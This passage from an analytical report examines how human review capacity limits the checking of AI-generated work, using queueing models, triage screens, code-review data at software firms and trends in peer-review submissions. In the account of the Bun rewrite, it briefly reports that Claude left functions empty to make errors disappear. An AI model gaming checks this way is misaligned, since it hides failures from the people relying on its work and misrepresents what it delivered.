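These savings range from about a quarter to a half, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If people had to review every piece of output, they could keep up with that growth only if interfaces kept improving at an unlikely pace. AI checking could save far more time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

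### The supply of future reviewers

Reviewers have usually learned to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves, often while making a few. If AI takes over junior jobs, there may be fewer people able to check its work in 20 years' time. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with a simple equation:

yearly change in experience = measurable work + practice − (rate of loss × existing experience)

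Experience disappears as people retire or their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose 10% of it disappears each year and people do one unit of measurable work a year, which keeps experience steady at 10 units. If AI cuts that work to 0.4 units and nothing replaces it, experience falls to 6.2 units after ten years and eventually to 4. At constant wages, verifying a task would cost 1.6 times as much after ten years and eventually 2.5 times as much. The shortage develops slowly, so firms could cut junior hiring for years before noticing a problem.

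Many young people couldn't afford to pay for the training they no longer get at work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models a working life in two stages, first as a novice and then as an expert. Its novices have no savings, so they pay for their training by accepting lower wages to work beside skilled experts. When AI can do the novices' work, experts have less reason to take them on.

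Junior hiring appears to have weakened. Catalini and colleagues cite American research that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that employment of experienced workers held steady, and that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites more recent payroll data in which the gap for young workers is widening, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work.

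Having fewer junior jobs might not reduce the number of capable reviewers. The equation for experience leaves out time spent directing and checking AI, in effect assuming that people learn nothing from it. That seems too pessimistic, since teachers have long used flawed examples to train students. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a possible shift in entry-level jobs towards judgement and evaluation, though firms may then expect applicants to have those skills already.

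*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a call-centre career path in which a new employee starts by handling calls alongside AI, moves on to difficult cases, then evaluates the AI's conversations and eventually supervises operations. Firms may be reluctant to pay for this training because trainees can leave for a competitor. Catalini and colleagues put more hope in AI-generated simulations, which could give a trainee auditor hundreds of realistic frauds to find in a year instead of the handful that turn up at work. We can't tell from the payroll data whether either approach would produce good reviewers, because the data cover the number of jobs but not how well people check.

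## How a fixed amount of review time gets divided

A team has a limited number of hours a week for review, however skilled its reviewers are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, compares those hours with the time it would take to review all the output. If 200 reports a week each need 30 minutes and the reviewers have 80 hours, they can cover 80% of the work. They can leave 40 reports unread or cut every review to 24 minutes, and they will miss more errors either way.

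Even a team with enough total hours can fall behind, because work arrives unevenly and some of it takes far longer than average.

### How missed errors lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a single queue. Tasks arrive at random, and the team handles them one at a time, either by hand or with AI. In the AI version, a person reviews each draft and misses some of the errors, which come back as extra work for the same team. If the team can supply one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is:

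W = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of tasks arriving per hour, and T is the human time one task takes, including any rework. E[T] is the average of T, and E[T²] is the average of its square. λ × E[T] is the share of time the team is busy. It has to stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit.

Long tasks have a disproportionate effect on waiting time because the formula squares T. An eight-hour task takes eight times as long as a one-hour task but adds 64 times as much to the average of T². More tasks arrive while the team is busy with the longer task, and each of them waits longer.

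Suppose one task arrives every two hours on average, so λ is 0.5, and each takes exactly one hour by hand. Then E[T] and E[T²] are both 1, and the average wait is half an hour. With AI, each draft takes 0.3 hours to review, but 5% come back needing eight more hours. Average human time falls to 0.7 hours. The average of T² rises to 3.53, however, and the wait becomes:

W = 0.5 × 3.53 / (2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7)) ≈ 1.36 hours

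AI has cut the work per task by 30% but nearly tripled the wait. The next table shows how the comparison changes as the team gets busier.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand (hours) | Average wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.79 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.29 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 5.01 |
| 1.2 | no limit | 13.2 |

AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.89 tasks arrive per hour. At that rate, the team working by hand is so close to its limit that any saving in average time shortens the wait a great deal. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own example, 15% of drafts come back for repair but the repairs are shorter, and AI starts to help at 0.76 tasks per hour.

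Frequent small repairs cause less waiting than rare large ones. If 10% of the drafts came back and each needed four hours, the average human time would still be 0.7 hours, but the wait would be only 0.74 hours.

The longer wait also depends on people taking work in order of arrival. Suppose repairs come back as separate jobs, and reviewers put them aside whenever a new draft arrives. By standard queueing theory, new drafts then wait less than two minutes on average. A repair takes about 11 hours from arrival to completion, compared with about nine when reviewers work in order of arrival. Large teams are also partly protected from the longer wait, since a long repair occupies one person while the others keep working.

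The model therefore fits best where all the work has to pass through one or two people, such as the only senior engineer who can approve a change. Bartolucci and Vivo have this kind of bottleneck in mind, but they haven't yet tested the model on records from a real team.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team that gets 1.2 one-hour tasks per hour can never catch up by hand. AI can reduce its load only if:

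review time + (share of drafts that come back × hours of rework) < time to do the task by hand

In the example, the left side is 0.3 + 0.05 × 8, or 0.7 hours, so AI helps. If 10% of drafts came back instead of 5%, the left side would be 1.1 hours, and AI would make the overload worse. The condition doesn't include the time the AI takes to write a draft.

At 1.2 tasks per hour, the team also has to use AI for more than 56% of its tasks to keep the queue from growing. Even if it uses AI for all of them, the average wait is over 13 hours.

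A manager can easily misjudge whether the condition holds because rework is harder to record than review. If mistakes reach customers or another department, the team's records will show a lighter load even though other people are fixing those mistakes.

### Why busy reviewers check less

These calculations give every draft the same review time, but experienced reviewers can often tell which drafts look risky. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how such a reviewer should respond to a growing queue. The reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below a threshold:

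threshold = θ / (κ × K)

θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of review, including the delay to everything else in the queue. K is the loss from an error that gets through, and κ (kappa) measures how quickly review reduces the risk.

Suppose that every 21 minutes of review halves the remaining risk (κ = 2) and that a missed error is as bad as losing ten hours of work. On a quiet day, an hour of review time is valued at one hour of work, so the threshold is 5% and a draft with a 30% chance of error gets 54 minutes. On a busy day, an hour of review time is valued at four hours of work, so the threshold rises to 20% and the same draft gets 12 minutes. Lijo's reviewer also stopped when another minute was worth more than the loss it would prevent, but the value of that minute did not depend on the queue.

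People check less during busy periods, which is most harmful if those periods also bring riskier work, as the end of a financial quarter might. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, a riskier mix of drafts raises the threshold for checking from 11% to 33%, because the extra checking and rework make the queue longer.

The argument assumes that a missed error does the same harm however busy the team is. That is reasonable when the harm falls on a customer. But if the only harm is repair time for the same team, a longer queue means that time spent on repairs delays more work, just as time spent on reviews does, so the threshold doesn't move. A busy team that will soon have to fix its own mistakes therefore has much less reason to skip checks.

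Similar reasoning predates AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) studies services such as medical diagnosis, where each extra test delays the people waiting. It finds that, under certain conditions, the tester should settle for less certainty as the queue grows. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants adjusted less than they should have. They stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so both accuracy and delay were worse than necessary.

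The best field evidence on checking under time pressure comes from American patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. An examiner of AI patents gets 45 hours per application at one of the lower grades and 23 at the top grade. As examiners' time fell by about half, they searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

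Frakes and Wasserman held years of experience constant. Some promotions also let examiners decide without a senior colleague's approval, but others change only the time they have for review, which helps separate the effects of time and authority.

Under patent law, an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant the patent, so lack of time leads to more approvals. In an office where nothing goes out without a completed review, lack of time would lead to a longer backlog instead.

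Time pressure can also increase the number of AI drafts that need checking. Huang and colleagues add a time limit to their model of a worker who chooses between handwork and AI. Suppose the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and needs only 1 point of effort to do the task by hand. With the success rates and payoffs of their main example, handwork is worth 3.5 points to the worker and an unchecked AI draft 3.1, so the worker chooses handwork. If a deadline leaves time for only 0.6 points of effort, the worker can't do the task by hand and submits the AI draft unchecked, and the employer gets 4.9 points instead of 7.2. A deadline also gives workers who can spot mistakes less time to look for them.

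A more reliable AI can have the same effect without any deadline. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the draft becomes worth 3.8 points to this worker, who stops working by hand, and the employer's gain falls from 7.2 points to 6.2. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check. But it is much easier for an employer to see how long someone had a document open than how carefully they read it.

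### Choosing what to check

Many teams use triage, in which a cheap first look decides which items get a careful check. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much this can achieve. A screen scores K items, and people then carefully check at most B of them. The expected number of useful checks can't exceed:

B × (p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B))

A check is useful if it tells people something they need to know, and p is the share of all items whose checks would be useful. J is the information, in bits per item, that the screen gives about which items those are. Without a screen, J is zero and people find B × p useful items by chance. The screen's contribution grows at most with the square root of J × K × B, so quadrupling any one of these can at best double it.

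Suppose 5% of 10,000 items are worth checking and people have time to check 100 carefully. If they choose at random, they will find five of the worthwhile items on average. A perfect screen would provide 0.29 bits of information per item about which ones are worth checking. A weak screen that provides only 0.001 bits could raise the average from five to at most 24.

Whether a screen gets close to this ceiling depends on its scores. The table shows what the same weak screen would achieve if its scores followed a bell curve, and how three possible improvements would change that result.

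| Method | Useful items found |
|---|---|
| 100 checks chosen at random | 5.0 |
| 100 checks chosen by the weak screen | 7.6 |
| Screen with four times the information | 11.0 |
| Four times as many items screened | 8.1 |
| Four times as many careful checks | 27.9 |

Extra checks add the most, but they also use scarce review time. People would need to do about 50 extra checks to match the better screen. If each check takes an hour, the better screen saves about 50 hours on every batch of 10,000 items. Screening more items adds very little, because the best 100 of 40,000 score only slightly higher than the best 100 of 10,000.

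Screening more items is more useful when a few score far above the rest, as a legal brief that cites a nonexistent court case might. Suppose the team screens 100 times as many items but still checks only the 100 highest-scoring ones. The average score of those 100, measured from the overall mean, rises by about half if scores follow a bell curve, but roughly fourfold if they follow one of the heavy-tailed curves that Lei You considers, in which extreme scores are more common.

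Screening more items also produces more false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a screen wrongly flagging 1% of harmless actions produces one false alarm per 100 actions but 10,000 per million. At five minutes each, those alarms would take one person more than 20 working weeks. Fixed review time therefore limits how sensitive the screen can be.

The most suspicious items aren't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by the chance of an error multiplied by how easy the error is to fix and how serious it is, divided by the effort needed to review the answer. They compared this with ranking by the chance of error alone on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With enough time to review 144 answers, almost all the answers each method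 picked were wrong. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors found by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those found by the fuller ranking.

However, the fuller ranking selected none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied for review, and it left more of the serious errors in place. Park and colleagues set the values for seriousness and ease of repair themselves, and they gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could fix. A bank might well prefer catching and withholding such an answer to correcting a misprinted figure.

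### Rules for spending a review budget

Under the threshold formula, reviewers consider both the stakes and their own doubts about a draft. In the earlier quiet-day example, a missed error wasted ten hours, and reviewers skipped drafts with less than a 5% chance of error. That cutoff would fall to 0.5% if a missed error wasted 100 hours and rise to 50% if it wasted one hour.

The same rule applies within a single document. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) proposes that AI assess every aspect of a long document, such as a scientific manuscript's novelty, soundness and clarity, while a person reviews only the aspects where human judgement would most improve the final decision. Learning where the AI goes wrong also reduces the number of checks needed. In simulations from *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), a method that learned which questions most needed human answers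 was as accurate as spreading the effort evenly, but used 18% to 23% fewer human answers.

Reviewing the answers an AI seems least sure of is a poor way to catch its confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested screens for choosing which answers to review, using financial questions and enough review time for 20% of the answers. Picking answers at random would catch about 20% of any kind of error. Screens that used only the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors, so some did worse than chance. Screens that used the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but still missed most of these errors.

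A team that checks only flagged items may never discover such a blind spot. If 2% of the items that the screen passes contain errors, checking 20 passed items at random each week gives a 98% chance of finding at least one error within ten weeks. Like Lijo's run of error-free drafts, a clean sample stops being good evidence once the AI or the mix of work changes.

Random checks also make a screen harder to game. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people who learn a fixed threshold can keep their submissions just below it. If a false claim gains someone $1,000 and reviewers check 5% of unflagged claims at random, a penalty of over $20,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average, provided a check always exposes a false claim.

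Limiting incoming work helps most when a team is almost full. In the table of waiting times, reducing arrivals from 0.95 to 0.9 tasks per hour cuts the average wait for review by hand from 9.5 hours to 4.5. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. The cap makes applicants choose their best ideas, which they usually know better than a reviewer does on first reading. But it excludes a seventh application even if the idea is good, and a large laboratory may be able to spread its applications among several lead researchers.

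Charging for submissions lets people decide whether an extra one is worth the cost. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* shows that free entry leads to overcrowding because people consider their own wait but ignore the delay they cause others, and that a toll can correct this. When one-hour tasks arrive at a rate of 0.9 per hour, an extra task waits 4.5 hours on average but adds a total of about 45 hours to other tasks' waits. At 0.5 tasks per hour, it adds one hour. The right charge therefore rises steeply as the arrival rate nears capacity.

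IJCAI-ECAI, a joint AI conference planned for 2026, adopted a simple version of this. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charges $100 for each paper that has an author on another submission, and the money goes towards supporting reviewers. Exempting other papers protects people with only one paper, but $100 may not deter a well-funded laboratory.

Review can also depend on when the reviewing organisation gets paid. The Patent Office has a financial incentive to grant patents when its income falls short, so Frakes and Wasserman proposed restructuring patent fees in a paper published by the Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group. A fee that applicants pay regardless of the decision avoids this problem and can also fund more review. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal research, reports an estimate that doubling patent examination time would cost $660 million a year in user fees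 and save more than $900 million in application and litigation costs.

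## Code review as AI writes more software

Software teams face the same choices as patent offices, but AI already writes much of what they have to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Programming platforms also record who commented on each change and when, so researchers can measure review directly.

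### How a change gets reviewed

A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, a request to accept the change into the project. It shows a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Automated tests run, and one or more colleagues read the diff and ask for corrections. If they approve it, someone merges the change into the main copy. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert (undo) it. Anyone can propose changes to most open-source projects, and a small group of maintainers decides what to merge.

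Human review used to keep up with writing without anyone planning it. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that experienced engineers could check a change faster than their junior colleagues could write it. People also learned how the whole program fit together by reading each other's changes. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent now writes a thousand lines in five to seven minutes, while a person needs 25 to 50 minutes to read them.

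### Who does the extra reviewing

The review load began to shift before agents arrived. GitHub released the first version of Copilot, which suggested code as people typed, as a preview in June 2021. It officially supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who used the supported languages with contributors who used others.

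Occasional contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers, who know the code best, reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests needed 2.4% more revision.

The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole drop in commits. A 6.5% rise in review time would use up 19% of coding time only for people who already spent about three times as long reviewing as coding. Some core developers may have left routine work to newcomers who now had Copilot.

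*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), which covers 7,637 projects, found a similar rise of about 6% in core developers' reviews. But reviews per core developer rose by only 1.6%, while the number of core developers who reviewed anything rose by 3.7%. A project with two maintainers can't spread the work this way, as larger projects can.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

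Over ten months, Copilot's agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository of Microsoft's .NET team. The team merged 535 of them, which added more than 95,000 lines. According to daily.dev's summary of the team's report, about two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. The agent succeeded at 85% of clean-up tasks but only 55% of attempts to make the code run faster. Its success rate rose from 42% to about 71% after it received better setup instructions, although the agent itself may also have improved during those months.

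*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research that found open-source maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, even when the same developers submit both kinds to the same projects. Maintainers also accept larger changes less often. When researchers examined a sample of rejected requests by hand, most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code did not build or pass its tests. A separate study found that maintainers closed most rejected requests without commenting on a single line.

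*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity is associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agents'. A person who gets comments usually answers them and improves the change. When an agent wrote the code, a long discussion may mean that something is badly wrong or that nobody is acting on the comments.

Projects nevertheless merge agents' changes faster than people's, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), though that comparison leaves out changes that were never merged. Many of the agents' merged changes also skip review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for agents' changes to tests, 41% for their reorganisations of existing code and 25% for their bug fixes. For human changes of every type, it was between 8% and 14%. Maintainers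 seem to be deciding which of the agents' changes to review based on risk, although a bad test can let later errors through.

Over time, fewer projects have merged all their agents' changes without review, but the total amount of unreviewed code can still grow if agents submit a larger share of the changes. Suppose a project skips review for 10% of human changes and 40% of agents' changes, and agents submit a tenth of the total. It merges 13% of all changes without review. If agents later submit half the changes and the project skips review for only 35% of theirs, that figure rises to 22.5%. The true figures are uncertain because the study identifies agents by their accounts, so a change that AI wrote but a person submitted may count as human.

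Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell. The rate was much lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a careful reader may find nothing to object to.

### Waiting times and defects inside companies

Most figures from inside companies come from firms that sell tools for managing or reviewing code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data from one of them, Faros AI, on over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average request was 154% larger, which implies about five times as much changed code. Yet these teams completed only 21% more tasks, and review time rose by 91%.

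Osmani reports newer Faros data, from March 2026, on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review duration rose more than fivefold, merges without any review rose by 31%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Review duration can include waiting time as well as reading time, and waits lengthen sharply as a team nears its capacity. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted ones as in the others.

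Another of Osmani's comparisons is misleading. He uses figures from the analytics company GitClear to argue that AI brings four times the code for about a tenth more value. The first figure comes from comparing daily AI users with people who don't use AI, and the second comes from comparing the AI users with themselves a year earlier, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much of the extra code was worthless.

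Using AI to review code hasn't clearly solved the problem of keeping up with reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Reviewers there described a heavier burden, partly because review requests were larger and more numerous and partly because the people submitting code took too little responsibility for what AI had written. People who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI may still have helped them, because the most overloaded people may have been the most likely to try it.

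LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit paid for the survey.

| LeadDev survey, November 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Call review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Say their organisation relies on agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
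| Are very confident they understand AI-written changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
| Say developers still manually review most or all AI-written code | 82% |
| Say reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| Say review has become slower / faster since they adopted AI | 38% / 25% |

A company that sells AI review benefits from the finding that human reviewers are overloaded, and the respondents may not be typical. But the survey does suggest that people often review code manually without fully understanding it. Asked how well they understood AI-written code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail.

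### Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The later figure may describe the busiest days, because Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The early September rate is still almost seven times the May average.

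At ten minutes per change, reading 2,500 changes a day would take 52 people eight hours each, and reading 30,000 would take 625 people. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic had predicted that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude. By October, its engineers instead said the bottleneck was the systems that store, build and test code, as one would expect if people had stopped reading most of the code.

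In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt (2026) call human time and attention the scarce resource and describe how Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews changes in a separate, smaller repository. Claude tests each change and looks for bugs before a person sees it. A program then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), changes to some parts of the codebase, including billing and the automatic updater, always need a person to review them.

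At this rate, human reviewers can end up setting the rules and reading the riskiest changes, while the author is responsible for the rest. The author may also have little time. LeadDev reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was handling around 250 pull requests a month, or eight or nine a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each, including time spent instructing agents.

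Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merges, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that less human reading doesn't have to cause more visible failures. But if merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The revert rate also leaves out faults that the team fixes with a new change and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

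### Two rewrites that went faster than reading

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days. GitHub took about 14.5 weeks to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust. The table compares the time each project took with the time one person would need just to read the new code at 20 to 40 lines a minute.

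| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | over 1 million | over 800,000 |
| Time taken | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Total reading time | 420–830 hours | 330–670 hours |
| Reading needed to keep pace | 38–76 hours a day | 23–46 hours a week |

Claude rewrote Bun in Rust faster than one person could read the code, so Sumner supervised the process instead (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating common patterns, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days. When Claude began leaving functions empty to make errors disappear, he changed its instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

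The main check was a set of tests with about a million assertions, each specifying what Bun should do in some situation. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. After the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

A translation is unusually easy to check in this way because the old program already defines correct behaviour. Reviewers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, instead of working out from each line what its author wanted. The tests also predated the translation, so they didn't reflect Claude's misunderstandings of the old code. Much of the human attention that made the 11 days possible had gone into Bun and its tests since 2021.

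Claude Code switched to the new Bun on 17 June, and Sumner wrote three weeks later that barely anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but the company took a risk by running its own product on the new version.

GitHub kept more human review. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes 128 pull requests that replaced the old code piece by piece while the team kept releasing new versions. The pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each, or between two and a half and five hours of reading. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Stephen Toub, the engineer in charge, as writing that a single developer did most of the work in a few months. Toub estimated that before agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

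Speed itself makes rewrites easier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites used to overrun because colleagues kept adding features to the original, so a nine-month estimate could turn into two years. The original changes very little during an 11-day rewrite.

New features have no original to compare with. Agents often write the tests for them too, and these tests can encode the wrong behaviour, according to daily.dev's summary of the .NET report. Anthropic's replacement for Git, the standard system for storing code, needed more people because they had to design something new. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) reports that seven engineers built it and several related tools in five months. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says that skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering the system to meet hypothetical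 concerns.

### How open-source maintainers have responded

Maintainers can't count on the author of an unexpected pull request to fix what goes wrong later. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 26% called them a major one. Most also said they were receiving more pull requests.

Some projects have removed the reward for submitting. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty, which had paid people who reported security flaws. Xu and colleagues write that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers without giving them anything useful to act on. A bounty encourages people to send in weak reports if AI can write them with almost no effort. Ending it removes that incentive, but also the reward for people who find real flaws.

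Other maintainers use AI to sort incoming pull requests. Osmani has agents go through batches of them on his own projects and decide which need his attention. Automatic first checks have also become common among companies. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says more than 12,000 organisations run Copilot's review on every pull request.

### Whether people should still read code

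The podcaster Conor Bronsdon writes, "I don't read code anymore," and argues in *My Robot Army* (2026) that most programmers should stop too, because reading code slows down both them and their agents. He has models from different companies check each other's work and deals only with exceptions and matters of judgement. His advice does not extend to critical systems where a failure could kill people.

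Wang and the other Claude Code engineers make the more careful argument that whether a person read the code is a poor guide to what could go wrong, and that teams should ask which check is most likely to catch each kind of mistake. The LeadDev results partly support this, since a reviewer who follows the intent but not the details will miss many bugs that a test would find.

The main objection is that people who stop reading code lose the understanding they need to direct it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learning a new programming library with AI understood it less well, were worse at finding errors, and did not finish significantly faster on average. Those developers were learning something new, so the results are weaker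 evidence about experts who already know a system and stop reading its latest changes.

The Claude Code team has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Large programs outgrew any one person's memory long before AI, but each part usually had an author who could explain it. An agent can explain unfamiliar code, which may be enough for most repairs. But if the agent's own mistake caused the failure, its explanation is much less reassuring, because nobody on the team can tell whether it is right.

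Both sides want people to make the important decisions, but they disagree about whether someone can do that well without having read the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this with "comprehension audits" at AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody in the group understood its design and behaviour, the work and any release that depended on it would stop until somebody did.

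Auditors would check only a sample, so audits need not take longer as the amount of code grows. The audits would also measure understanding directly, unlike counts of comments and approvals. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes further development depend on such a test.

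## Peer review as papers become cheap to write

When an academic journal receives a manuscript, an editor either rejects it at once, which is called a desk rejection, or invites experts in the subject to read it and write reports. These experts are usually unpaid and can say no, whereas a software company can tell an engineer to review a change. The amount of reviewing a journal can do therefore depends on how many experts agree to help.

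### How fast submissions are growing

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to Elsevier | 3.5 million | over 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Submissions to Springer Nature | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | over 30% |
| Papers submitted to arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3% |

Elsevier and Springer Nature are two of the largest academic publishers, and arXiv is a free site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the economist Achim took the Elsevier figures from its parent company's annual reports and the arXiv figures from the site's own statistics. Springer Nature's 2025 total comes from its press release, *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), and its 2024 total from Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. By comparison,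 Achim cites an estimate that scientific publications grew 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

Publications are growing more slowly than submissions. Springer Nature published 482,000 research articles in 2024, about 21 for every 100 manuscripts it received, and 539,000 in 2025, about 17 for every 100. Some of that drop is due to timing, since many papers that arrived late in 2025 will appear in 2026. Publishers' submission totals also include some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to another journal.

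The growth sped up in 2026. Josh Dahl runs ScholarOne, a submission system that handles roughly 25% of published articles. His *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that journals using the system received 33% more submissions in the first quarter than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter and 20% at those getting more than 1,500. People who submit careless AI-written papers might well choose small journals with part-time editors, but so might honest researchers in growing fields, and Dahl says the data can't separate the two.

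### What AI does to output and prose

The best evidence that AI caused part of the growth comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. Scientists who began drafting with language models then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. If half of all researchers started using these tools and wrote 40% more, total output would rise by 20%, about as much as Elsevier's submissions grew in 2025. But some people may start using AI because they already have several papers to finish, in which case AI didn't cause the whole increase.

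Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with it. Sophisticated prose used to take skill and time, and people who put that much into the writing had often put a lot into the research too. With a language model, people can produce such prose without putting that effort into the research. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, though, and some reviewers may have marked down papers because they sounded like a chatbot.

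When anyone can write well, editors lose a useful clue to a paper's quality. The clue was unfair, though, because it penalised good scientists who wrote poor English. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (*Large language models reshape the language of science*, 2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, especially among authors working in countries where English isn't the native language. For many of them, AI probably removed an obstacle unrelated to the quality of their work.

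### Are reviewers withdrawing?

In 2018, people accepted 43% of the invitations to review sent through ScholarOne. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) puts the share at 22% in 2024, although other accounts of the same data give the period of the fall as 2018–2025. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each reviewer they get, up from 2.3.

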